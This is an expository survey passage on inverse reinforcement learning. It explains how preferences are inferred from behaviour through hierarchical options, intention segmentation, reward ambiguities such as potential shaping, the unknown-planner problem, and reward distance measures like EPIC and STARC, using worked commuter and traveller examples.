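BIHRL, as published, lists every option sequence that fits the observed actions. Cundy and Filan estimate that there are *n*^*m* such sequences if a path passes *m* landmarks and the person could have started an option to each from *n* earlier places. This number grows exponentially with *m*. They left out Wikispeedia paths of more than 20 clicks, which were less than 0.3% of the data, because of the computation involved.

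The likelihood doesn't require a complete list, however. How someone reached a state doesn't affect which option they choose next, so a program can add up the sequences as it moves along the path. Let F(j) be the total probability of all the option sequences that explain the path as far as state *j* and end there. It starts at 1 for the first state, and for later states:

F(j) = Σ (over earlier states i) F(i) × Σ (over options o) P(o | sᵢ) × P(o produces the path from i to j)

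In the small example, F is 0.165 at the workplace. Multiplying by the 0.881 probability of then going west gives 0.145, which matches the total in the table. A 20-click path can be divided into consecutive stretches in 524,288 ways, but it has only 210 pairs of an earlier and a later state.

The program must also recalculate the value of every option whenever it considers a new reward or set of options. The number of possible options is enormous. Even if each option assigns just one action to each state, there are *A*^*S* possible policies for *A* actions and *S* states. (Cundy and Filan write *S*^*A*, which is usually much smaller.) The taxi world has six actions and 500 states, so the number of policies has 390 digits, and the unknown set of options could contain any combination of them. Cundy and Filan concede that their search would not scale to the 150 options in Wikispeedia. A practical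 system would need strong prior assumptions about which skills people have.

### Shortcuts and errands

In BIHRL, the hierarchy is in how the agent plans. The taxi driver goes past work because it makes planning easier, and the visit has no value in itself. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, put the hierarchy in the task instead. In their warehouse example, a worker must collect one to three items on the way to a destination. The worker earns the reward only after visiting every item on the list, so the task requires any detour to an item.

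Their program infers the lists from several of the worker's paths. It can use any number of lists, but its prior strongly favours reusing a list. If seven paths share a list, the prior probability that the eighth has a new one is about 0.2%.

In an experiment, 29 people watched eight paths for each job and judged how many lists there were and which items were on them. The model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.973, which fell to 0.644 when the model analysed each path separately. In one job, every path included item 5 along with other items, but only item 5 required a detour. Both the people and the full model concluded that only item 5 was on the list.

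So Nakahashi and colleagues' model would probably infer from the detour that the taxi driver had to visit the workplace, whereas BIHRL could infer that the driver did not care about the workplace and attribute the same detour to limits on the driver's planning.

The distinction determines what help is useful from an assistant. Showing the taxi driver a shorter route would help, but running an errand at the driver's workplace would be pointless. A warehouse worker would have no use for a shorter route that missed an item on the list. Nakahashi and colleagues simulated a helper that watched a worker set off, inferred the list and fetched one of the items. After seeing only a few earlier paths, it helped almost as much as a helper that knew the true lists.

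Trips from different starting points can help separate the two cases. A required item stays on the route however long the detour, but if going via the workplace is only a familiar option, it becomes less attractive as the detour grows, and the driver should sometimes skip it, especially when B is close.

Cundy and Filan argue that a general reward function is more flexible than a list of subgoals and needs less knowledge of the task. This is true of rewards for single states, but a reward that depends only on the driver's current position cannot require the driver to visit the workplace before B. The state would also have to record whether the driver had visited the workplace. In principle, a system could consider both kinds of hierarchy, since a courier may have a required delivery and a favourite route.

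Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because the choice between lists doesn't depend on which list is more efficient from the worker's current position. To make the model more expressive, they suggest replacing its simple prior over lists with a probabilistic grammar.

### When the demonstrator names the options

Much of BIHRL's difficulty comes from the options being unobserved. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin et al., 2025) avoids this by having people demonstrate with options directly. Players controlled teams of two simulated boats in capture the flag, using keys for options such as *attack*, *guard* and *retreat*. Each boat followed its option until the player pressed another key. With the options recorded this way, BIHRL's likelihood would not need a sum over option sequences, because only one sequence would be possible.

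The researchers used 50 of these games to train two programs to imitate the players. One learned which option to choose, and the other learned the individual steering commands from the same games. Against a standard opponent, the first won 99 games out of 100 and the second won two.

The comparison shows how much easier it is to learn long tasks from options, but it doesn't test how people plan. The first program could use ready-made controllers for attacking and guarding, while the second had to learn these skills from the data. The players also had to express every intention through a fixed menu.

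To learn a reward function, Crowley and colleagues had the first program play with different amounts of randomness and assumed that more random games were worse. They removed any comparison in which the supposedly better game had a worse score or result. The learned reward tracked the true score well, even for games better than those in the training data. But the researchers had already given the program the scoring rules, so the method did not have to infer what the players wanted from their choices alone.

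In Zhou and Li's *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (2022), an engineer specifies the stages of a task, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and picking up an object, but not the reward for each event. A program infers these rewards from demonstrations. This gives the reward a readable structure, but a step that matters to the demonstrator cannot receive a reward of its own if the engineer left it out.

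### Dividing a demonstration by intention

People's intentions may also change during a demonstration without being labeled. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), earlier methods mostly group whole demonstrations and infer a reward function for each group. More recent work divides individual demonstrations into segments.

Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, do this for robots that learn from a few demonstrations. Their program looks for stretches of the demonstrations in which the movements head for the same subgoal and the sensor readings, such as the force on the robot's arm, are similar. Within each stretch, the only reward is for reaching the subgoal.

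The program judges a possible subgoal by comparing the value of the demonstrated route with that of the best route. With a discount rate of 0.9, the taxi driver's detour would score 0.81 as a way to reach B from the start, because it takes two extra moves. It would score 1 as a way to reach the workplace, so the program would tend to treat the workplace as the first subgoal.

In a simulated task, a robot arm approached a box, pushed it off a table, moved on to a turning point and came back. Willibald and Lee's method assigned 89.3% of the moments to the correct phase, compared with 41.8% for an earlier method that used only subgoals and 79.5% for one that used only sensor readings. The subgoal method was less accurate partly because it classified each move separately, and many moves towards the turning point could also have been moves towards the final position.

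Although this is a single simulated demonstration, it suggests that sensor readings can reveal changes of intention that movement alone does not. The method assumes that the demonstrator meant to reach every subgoal. This assumption suits a robot learning to lock a gripper onto a box, where skipping a step could cause a collision, but if the taxi driver gave the demonstration, the robot would learn to go past the workplace every time.

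Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, infer a full reward function for each intention. Their program, PRISM, uses a small neural network to estimate the current intention from what has happened so far. It then fits a separate reward function to the actions that seem to belong to each intention. Because PRISM calculates the intention at each step separately, the computation needed for this grows only in proportion to the number of steps and the number of intentions.

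The researchers applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze. It found three intentions: getting water, returning to the entrance and exploring. It also predicted the mice's moves better than an earlier method that used a fixed window of past states.

The number of intentions is hard to determine from the fit alone. Sheng and colleagues modelled recordings of people controlling robot arms, and predictions kept improving as they increased the number of intentions from two to six. With four, the intentions were recognisable as approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and making small adjustments. With five or more, the stretches of movement assigned to each intention became too short to interpret, and some represented passing movements of the gripper. As with a grammar that memorises its training plans, extra structure can improve the fit without revealing anything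 about what the person wanted.

Even a recognisable intention may be only a means to an end. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a long-running disagreement about whether an option should maximise only its own reward or also the reward for the whole task. If people's skills have their own rewards, a program may correctly infer a skill's goal without learning what the person values. For example, the reward for *go to work* would be highest at the workplace, even on a trip where the driver only wanted to reach B.

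Sheng and colleagues also tested PRISM on a simulated agent that heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier. PRISM predicted the agent's actions better than any other method tested. They also measured the error in the values given by the inferred rewards, where zero is perfect. They report that PRISM had the smallest error for both of the agent's intentions, but their figures show this only for giving up, where its error was 5.60, compared with 6.74 for a related method that assumes a single reward function. For reaching the goal, the single-reward method had a smaller error than PRISM (2.06 compared with 2.40), even though it predicted the agent's actions less well.

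## Why the same behaviour fits different preferences

Different rewards can lead to exactly the same behaviour, so more data cannot always prevent errors like PRISM's in inferring a reward. This is true even when the observer knows how the person turns preferences into actions. If the observer must infer that too, any reward can fit the behaviour.

### Different rewards for the same choices

A reward function that gives everything the same value makes every plan optimal, so it fits whatever a perfect planner does. The Boltzmann formula rules out this explanation, because under it someone who valued everything equally would choose at random, but other reward functions can still fit the same behaviour.

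Adding a constant to the reward for every step can leave behaviour unchanged. If every route to work takes two steps, the constant raises all the totals equally, so the choice stays the same. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change a perfect planner's choices either. For a noisy planner, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state *s*, called its potential. For a step from state *s* to state *s′*, the shaped reward is:

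R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *a* is the action and γ is the discount rate. Suppose a commuter can walk straight from home to the station or go through the park, and the trip ends at the station. Arriving there is worth 10, nothing else has any value, and γ is 0.9. If the park has a potential of 20 and the other two states have none, shaping changes the rewards as follows:

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
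|---|---|---|---|
| Home to station | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Home to park | 0 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 18 |
| Park to station | 10 | −20 | −10 |

Each route has the same value under the original and shaped rewards, even though the shaped reward seems to describe someone who loves entering the park and hates leaving it. The park route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 under the shaped one, and the direct route is worth 10 under both. The values match because, after discounting, shaping takes away what it added to a state when the commuter leaves it. With either reward, a perfect planner would therefore always walk straight to the station, and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1 would do so 73% of the time.

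Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea of shaping to Andrew Ng and colleagues, who proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a known β leaves only one ambiguity besides shaping. When an action has several possible outcomes, the observer can learn its expected reward but not how that reward is divided among the outcomes. For example, a bus that is late half the time might be worth 4 when on time and 0 when late, or 2 either way.

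Perfect behaviour reveals less about preferences than noisy behaviour. If the commuter always takes the direct route, the park route could be slightly worse or much worse. If the commuter takes the park route 27% of the time and β is 1, the park route must be worse by 1. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that are still learning how to act. If the observer knows only that an agent's choices become nearly as good as the best ones over time, the observer can learn the agent's preferred action in each state but nothing general about how it ranks the other actions.

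### When the differences start to matter

An assistant that plans in the same environment, with the same discount rate, can use any of these rewards safely. Problems can arise when something changes:

| Ambiguity | When it can lead to a wrong plan |
|---|---|
| A constant added to every step | Some routes now have more steps than others |
| Rewards multiplied by a positive number | The assistant has to weigh them against another person's rewards |
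| Potential shaping | The discount rate changes |
| Reward divided differently among outcomes | Some outcomes become more or less likely |

If γ falls to 0.5 in the park example, the direct route is still worth 10. The park route is worth 5 under the original reward but 18 + 0.5 × (−10) = 13 under the shaped one, so an assistant using the shaped reward would send the commuter through the park. Similarly, making the bus punctual 90% of the time raises its expected reward to 3.6 if punctuality mattered and leaves it at 2 otherwise.

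Shaping is harmless when only the map changes, provided that the reward depends on where each step leads. Many methods instead record a reward for each action in each state. The shaped reward for heading to the park would then be 18 even if the gate were locked and the commuter remained at home. A planner could collect 18 repeatedly by trying the gate.

Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, after even a small change in the discount rate or in the probabilities of outcomes, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include some that are as far apart as possible in the new environment. Their measure of distance ignores harmless differences between rewards. The result rules out a worst-case guarantee, but an observer with good reason to expect simple rewards, such as one for arriving at the station, could still choose well among the rewards that fit.

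### Watching someone in several environments

The best way to reduce these ambiguities is to watch the person somewhere else. A less patient commuter with the original reward would still walk straight to the station, so seeing a less patient commuter take that route would rule out the shaped reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine when two environments are enough. They assume noisy behaviour of a known kind, for which the reward must satisfy:

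r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ (over next states s′) T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*, λ is the amount of noise, T gives the probabilities of the next states, and v(s) is the value of being in state *s*. In a single environment, the observer can choose any values for *v* and get a reward that fits the behaviour, which leaves one free number for each state.

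A second environment gives another equation for the same reward, with its own *T*, *v* and possibly γ. Setting the two equations equal removes *r* and leaves two unknown values for each state. With three states, there are six unknowns, and five independent equations determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

Some ambiguities remain however many environments a person is observed in. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the person does. A commuter who loves sunshine and one who is indifferent to it may take the same routes every day, because neither can affect the weather. The difference would matter only to an assistant that could influence the weather they experience, for example by choosing their holiday destination.

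Real observers also have limited data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that compares IRL with similar methods in economics, cites a proof that the condition on independent equations is not enough in that case. If two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

Choosing the environments well therefore helps. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), a program can choose the environment for the next demonstration, for example by setting the road conditions in a driving simulator. It tries each environment in turn, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour elsewhere. In experiments, this method needed up to five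 times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

An observer cannot rearrange a city to study one commuter, but can get some of the same evidence from how the commuter responds to road closures and cancelled trains. But all these methods assume that the observer knows how the person plans. Villin and colleagues assume a known level of noise, and their guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the person departs from the assumed behaviour.

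### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never occurred, to show that the problem is not a lack of data.

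The observer then looks for pairs of a planner p and a reward function R that produce this policy, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every reward function, some planner produces π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

If a set of preferences and a decision rule together fit the behaviour, their opposites fit it too. If a plane is worth 3 and a car 1, someone who picks the highest value takes the plane. If they are worth −3 and −1, someone who picks the lowest value also takes the plane. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because reversing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. The formula rules out reversed preferences only if we assume that β is positive.

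Consider the graduate student who usually drives but flies when someone else pays. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | How the student chooses | What the student wants | Best booking for a funded trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the best plan available | Prefers planes to cars, and cars to hitchhiking | Plane |
| Anti-rational | Takes the worst plan available | Prefers hitchhiking to cars, and cars to planes | Car, or hitchhiking if possible |
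| Indifferent to reward | Drives without funding and flies with it, regardless of preferences | Could be anything | Unknown |

All three explanations predict the funded trips equally well. Rescaling leads to the first explanation only because it assumes the student chooses whichever feasible plan they prefer.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example of reversed preferences than the anti-rational student. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the cards to do it. These goals are exact opposites, but calling is sensible under either one, given the belief that goes with it.

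### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They argue that this would not lead an observer to the true preferences:

1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the person's policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore needs only a short extra instruction to become a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
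2. A planner that ignores reward is just the policy with an instruction to disregard the input. Combined with a reward of zero everywhere, it is close to the simplest possible explanation.
3. The opposite of any pair needs only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.
4. The true pair probably needs much more information, because it has to specify how irrational the person is in each situation.

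They prove the first three steps for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's preferences would have to separate this effect from how much they really valued each item, and explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so the policy alone may not determine which behaviour is a mistake and which reflects a preference.

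The third step is less decisive than it looks, because "about as simple" allows for small differences. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference would favour one of the two opposites by about 1,000 to 1. But which one it favoured could depend on the programming language. Someone could even design a language in which the true pair had the shortest program, but they would need to know which pair was true first.

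Researchers use simplicity to argue for explanations without rewards. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people learn social scripts, including scripts for behaving rationally, instead of maximising a built-in reward. On this view, the student might drive because that is what students do. The paper argues that this theory explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions, so Occam's razor favours it. Unlike the indifferent planner, the theory is a serious account of where behaviour comes from and could make new predictions. Still, it shows that preferring simpler explanations can lead to one that doesn't involve individual preferences at all.

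### How bad the mistake could be

If every reward function remains possible, an assistant cannot rule out serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

Suppose the assistant must book a plane or a car, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The maximum regret is 2, when it books an option worth −1 instead of one worth 1. Always booking the plane risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no strategy can do better. The theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out such large errors, not that they are likely.

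Watching the student in more environments would not help. Villin and colleagues can use new environments to eliminate rewards because their planner is fixed. When the planner is unknown, each new observation adds to the policy that the planner and reward must together explain. A student who takes the worst plan according to −*R* will make the same choices in every environment as one who takes the best plan according to *R*.

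### Assumptions about how people plan

Yet people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would be enough to rule out the anti-rational student.

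More detailed assumptions can come from psychology. Skalse and Abate describe methods that allow for people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, or who dislike risk. Cundy and Filan's model of the taxi driver assumes that people choose among familiar options. Each assumption lets a method explain a specific kind of mistake without treating it as a preference, but only if people really make that kind of mistake.

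*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that attention takes effort. A traveller who misses a cheaper train may not care about money, or may find comparing timetables too much trouble. The paper derives a set of linear inequalities that hold exactly when someone's actions are consistent with maximising utility minus a penalty for attention. Solving them gives a range of possible utilities and penalties. This range is useful for reporting what the evidence leaves uncertain, but it depends on the assumption about attention.

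Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that there is still relatively little work on people with limited rationality. It also says that predictions about new situations depend on assumptions that are hard to verify, though they can be accurate when those assumptions are at least approximately correct.

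In principle, the observer could also look inside the planner. If Alice works out her chances from the cards, she probably wants the money, and if she works them out from Bob's manner, she probably wants him to win. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled, so the observer would first have to work out which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob.

### Comparisons and corrections

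An easier way for an assistant to get more evidence is to ask the student whether they would choose a plane or a car if both were free. The answer would separate the student's preferences from their budget.

Questions can also resolve some reward ambiguities if they are worded clearly. Suppose the assistant asks the commuter to choose between walking to the park and walking to the station. If the walk ends at the chosen place, the park is worth 0 and the station 10 under the original reward, while the park is worth 18 under the shaped one, so the answer shows which reward is right. But the commuter may assume that the walk to the park continues to the station and judge it by its total value, as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proposes. The park is then worth 9 under both rewards, so the answer can't distinguish between them.

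Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, combine comparisons with demonstrations. Their program, LEOPARD, turns both into rankings, placing good demonstrations above anything the learning agent has done and failed ones below it. It then searches for a reward function that makes these rankings probable under the Boltzmann formula.

The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a robot run. Given both comparisons and good demonstrations, it earned more of the true reward than two existing methods on every task. The best mixture of feedback varied. Good demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, adding comparisons helped on a third, and the fourth benefited from failed demonstrations as well. However, the researchers simulated the feedback using the true reward, and the comparisons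 followed the formula LEOPARD assumes. The results therefore show that mixed evidence can help when the planner is known, but they do not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm. A correction shows how the person wants the movement to change, and its timing shows when the robot's behaviour became unacceptable. The researchers turn each correction into comparisons between the corrected movement and the one the robot had planned. To use the timing, they assume that the movement gets steadily worse until the person steps in.

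They tested how well each kind of evidence could identify the goal of the task and predict when the person would intervene. These results come from the comparison they used to choose their models, and lower numbers are better:

| Evidence | Error in identifying the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| How the person corrected, compared as whole movements | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
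| How the person corrected, compared step by step | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| When the person intervened | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |

A model that combined step-by-step corrections with their timing did about as well on each task as the better of the two used alone, and worked similarly well for people whose corrections it had not seen. So the timing of a correction is useful evidence that most earlier methods ignored. But Wang and Fitzgerald could not observe what the participants valued, so they could only test these two substitutes. The program also received the true goals during training. Identifying where an object should go is a much narrower problem than working out how someone would trade speed against care.

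Comparisons and corrections are behaviour as well, so the theorem applies to them. An anti-rational student would choose the worse option in every comparison and correct good bookings into bad ones. But comparisons let the assistant rely on a more plausible assumption, because someone is more likely to be able to say which of two journeys they prefer than to have planned a whole year of travel well. Even this assumption can fail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

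### Ends, means and habits in a plan grammar

A plan grammar describes behaviour, so it is compatible with any combination of planner and reward that produces the same plans. Li and colleagues' assumption that more probable plans are preferred is normative. Without rescaling, it comes close to another of the trivial explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which a person gets a reward for doing whatever they do, so the student must like driving because they drive.

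Each task in the hierarchy is ambiguous in the same way as the commuter's walk through the park. In the package-delivery grammar, a user might choose flying for its own sake, for fast delivery or out of habit.

Seeing what the user does when a faster train becomes available would help identify their preferences, but only with an assumption about how they plan. If they keep flying, they must value something about planes if they plan rationally, but may value nothing about them if they follow habits. Likewise, the taxi driver's detour could be a rational plan to run a required errand or a habit of taking a familiar route.

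Unlike Alice's procedure, which shows whether she wants the money, the learned hierarchy can't settle what the user prefers, because different hierarchies can fit the same plans equally well. The tasks that the program invents are therefore no evidence of how the user thinks. To find out whether the user cares about flying, an assistant could ask whether they would switch to a train that was just as fast and cost the same.

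## Testing inferred preferences beyond matched behaviour

A plan grammar that reproduces a year of someone's trips can still choose the wrong trip when the options change. How much this matters depends on the model's purpose. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where the goal is only to behave like the person, from preference elicitation, where the goal is to learn what the person wants. For imitation, the inferred preferences can be wrong as long as they lead to the right actions.

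Showing that a program has recovered someone's preferences requires more than comparing predicted with observed behaviour. A test can compare the inferred preferences directly with the true ones, or change the situation and measure how good the resulting plans are.

### From the best action to the full reward

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, use three kinds of measure for the error in an inferred reward, ordered here from weak to strong:

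1. The best-response distance is the true value lost by taking the action that looks best under the inferred reward.
2. The second measure turns the inferred and the true reward into Boltzmann policies with the same β, and takes the KL divergence between them.
3. Norm-based measures compare the reward values themselves, for example by taking the largest difference for any action.

Suppose a traveller values the plane at 6, the train at 3 and the bus at 0, and a program infers 6, 0 and 3. With β = 1, the traveller would take the plane 95.0% of the time, the train 4.7% and the bus 0.2%. In the inferred policy, the train and bus percentages are swapped.

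| Measure | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | The plane is best under both rewards | 0 |
| KL divergence between Boltzmann policies | (0.0473 − 0.0024) × 3 | 0.135 |
| Largest error in the values | 3 − 0 | 3 |

The program passes the first test perfectly and does fairly well on the second, because the traveller rarely takes the options it confuses. It fails the third, with an error half as large as the gap between the best and worst options. While planes are flying, this error doesn't affect an assistant that books the best option. If they stop, the assistant will book the bus and lose 3, the largest possible loss. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use the same pattern in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* to show why good behaviour in one environment is weak evidence about a reward.

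The third measure can also be too strict. Adding 10 to all three values produces an error of 10 without changing any choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prevent this by requiring the values to have a fixed total, which is 9 for both sets in the example. But this doesn't solve the problem of scale. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that the straight-line distance between two rewards can be huge when they rank everything the same way and tiny when they are opposites. Multiplying the traveller's values by 10 moves them a distance of 60 from the originals. The values 0.06, 0.03 and 0 are only 0.13 away from −0.06, −0.03 and 0, which rank the options in reverse.

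### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Two reward distances avoid these problems. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Both follow the same three steps:

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward function with a standard version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping.
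2. Normalise: divide by the size of the result, so that doubling every reward makes no difference.
3. Measure: calculate the distance between the two normalised rewards.

One way to canonicalise in STARC uses the value V(s) of each state for someone who follows a fixed policy, such as choosing at random:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The average, E, covers the action's possible outcomes S′, so it also removes differences in how a reward is divided among them.

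In the example of the commuter's walk through the park, the original and shaped rewards looked very different but led to the same choices. If the fixed policy is to toss a coin at home and γ is 0.9, home is worth 9.5 under both rewards, but the park is worth 10 under the original reward and −10 under the shaped one.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original, canonicalised | Shaped, canonicalised |
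|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to station | 10 | 10 | 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 | 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 |
| Home to park | 0 | 18 | 0 − 9.5 + 9 = −0.5 | 18 − 9.5 − 9 = −0.5 |
| Park to station | 10 | −10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | −10 + 10 = 0 |

The canonicalised rewards are identical, so the distance is 0.

For a single choice with no later steps, subtracting the average value is enough to canonicalise the rewards. The values 6, 3 and 0 become 3, 0 and −3, while 6, 0 and 3 become 3, −3 and 0. Dividing each set by its length (√18) and taking half the distance between them gives 0.5 for the program that got the traveller's best option right. On this scale, which Skalse and Abate use, 0 means that two rewards agree about every choice and 1 means that they are opposites.

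EPIC canonicalises without using the environment's transition probabilities:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. Any potential in the reward cancels out. EPIC then finds the correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards and calculates the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which combines the last two steps.

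Researchers can calculate EPIC from random states without knowing how the environment works, but those states may form impossible transitions, such as a step from home straight to another city. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may be inaccurate for these transitions because its training data contained nothing similar. The paper proposes DARD, a distance that uses the environment's real transitions. However, Skalse and colleagues give an example in which rewards for impossible transitions still affect DARD.

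### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret from following the best policy for the inferred reward:

regret ≤ 16K × (size of the true reward) × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

K is smaller when the transitions used to measure the distance resemble those that the policies produce. Even in the best case, where K is 1, a γ of 0.9 makes the limit 160 times the product of the reward's size and the distance. The limit is therefore informative only for very small distances, but it also applies to environments where nobody has tested the reward.

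Skalse and colleagues object that this formula compares regret with the size of the reward function instead of with the difference between the best and worst available policies. If that difference is only 0.1 but the reward function contains large numbers, a regret of 0.1 looks small even though the policy is as bad as the worst one available.

Their own guarantee uses the difference between the best and worst policies. If the inferred reward rates a new policy at least as highly as an old one, then switching to the new policy has a limited cost:

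true value lost ≤ U × (best possible value − worst possible value) × STARC distance

This covers every pair of policies, not only the best ones. For the traveller with three options, the worst switch is from tossing a coin between plane and train to always taking the bus. Both policies have an inferred value of 3, but the true value falls from 4.5 to 0.

Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit of the same form, so a large STARC distance means that some switch would cause high regret. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC has no such lower limit and can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies the same way in every environment. The constant U depends on the environment and the version of STARC, so a distance of 0.1 does not translate directly into an amount of regret.

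Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In a simulated robot-arm task, where they had to estimate the distance from samples, the estimate for two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimate for a reward and its opposite was correctly larger, at 1.71, but a researcher could not have used these estimates to confirm that two rewards were equivalent.

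STARC also depends on the environment. For example, the two rewards for the unreliable bus have a STARC distance of 0 when the bus is late half the time, but they stop being equivalent if it becomes more punctual. Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance in the environment where the reward will be used, which requires knowing what that environment will be like.

### Paying for the student's trip

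A transfer test measures the practical effect of errors in the inferred preferences. Researchers change which plans are feasible, have a planner choose among them using the inferred preferences, and measure its regret under the true preferences.

Take the graduate student who prefers to fly, and suppose that a plane is worth 3 to the student, a car 1 and a bus 0. In this invented record of 100 trips, flying was possible on only ten:

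| | Plane | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 trips without funding | – | 66 | 24 |
| 10 trips with funding | 8 | 1 | 1 |

One model learns the overall frequencies. The other treats the two kinds of trip as separate clusters and uses rescaling, which raises the plane's weight from 8 to 360.

| | Frequency model | Preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of plane, car, bus | 8%, 67%, 25% | 80%, 15%, 5% |
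| KL divergence from the 100 observed trips | 0 | 1.22 |
| Booking without funding | Car | Car |
| Regret without funding | 0 | 0 |
| Booking with funding | Car | Plane |
| Regret with funding | 2 | 0 |

The frequency model reproduces the record perfectly, while the preference model matches it much less closely. Both models make the same booking on unfunded trips. Only the funded trip shows that the frequency model has learned a habit rather than the user's preferences, and it loses 2 out of a possible 3 on that trip.

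One successful transfer does not validate the whole ranking. A model that ranked the bus above the car would also choose the plane, and its error would appear only if the flights were full. A harder test could add a night train that the student has never taken. A reward function based on speed and comfort could rank the train, but neither model could, because it is not in the record.

Gleave and colleagues ran a transfer test in which a simulated agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained new agents on several rewards, first in the original maze and then with the wall moved. The table gives the average score under the true reward, where higher is better. The researchers measured the EPIC distances on the movements of an agent that acted at random.

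| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Original maze | Wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from examples of the true reward | 0.04 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
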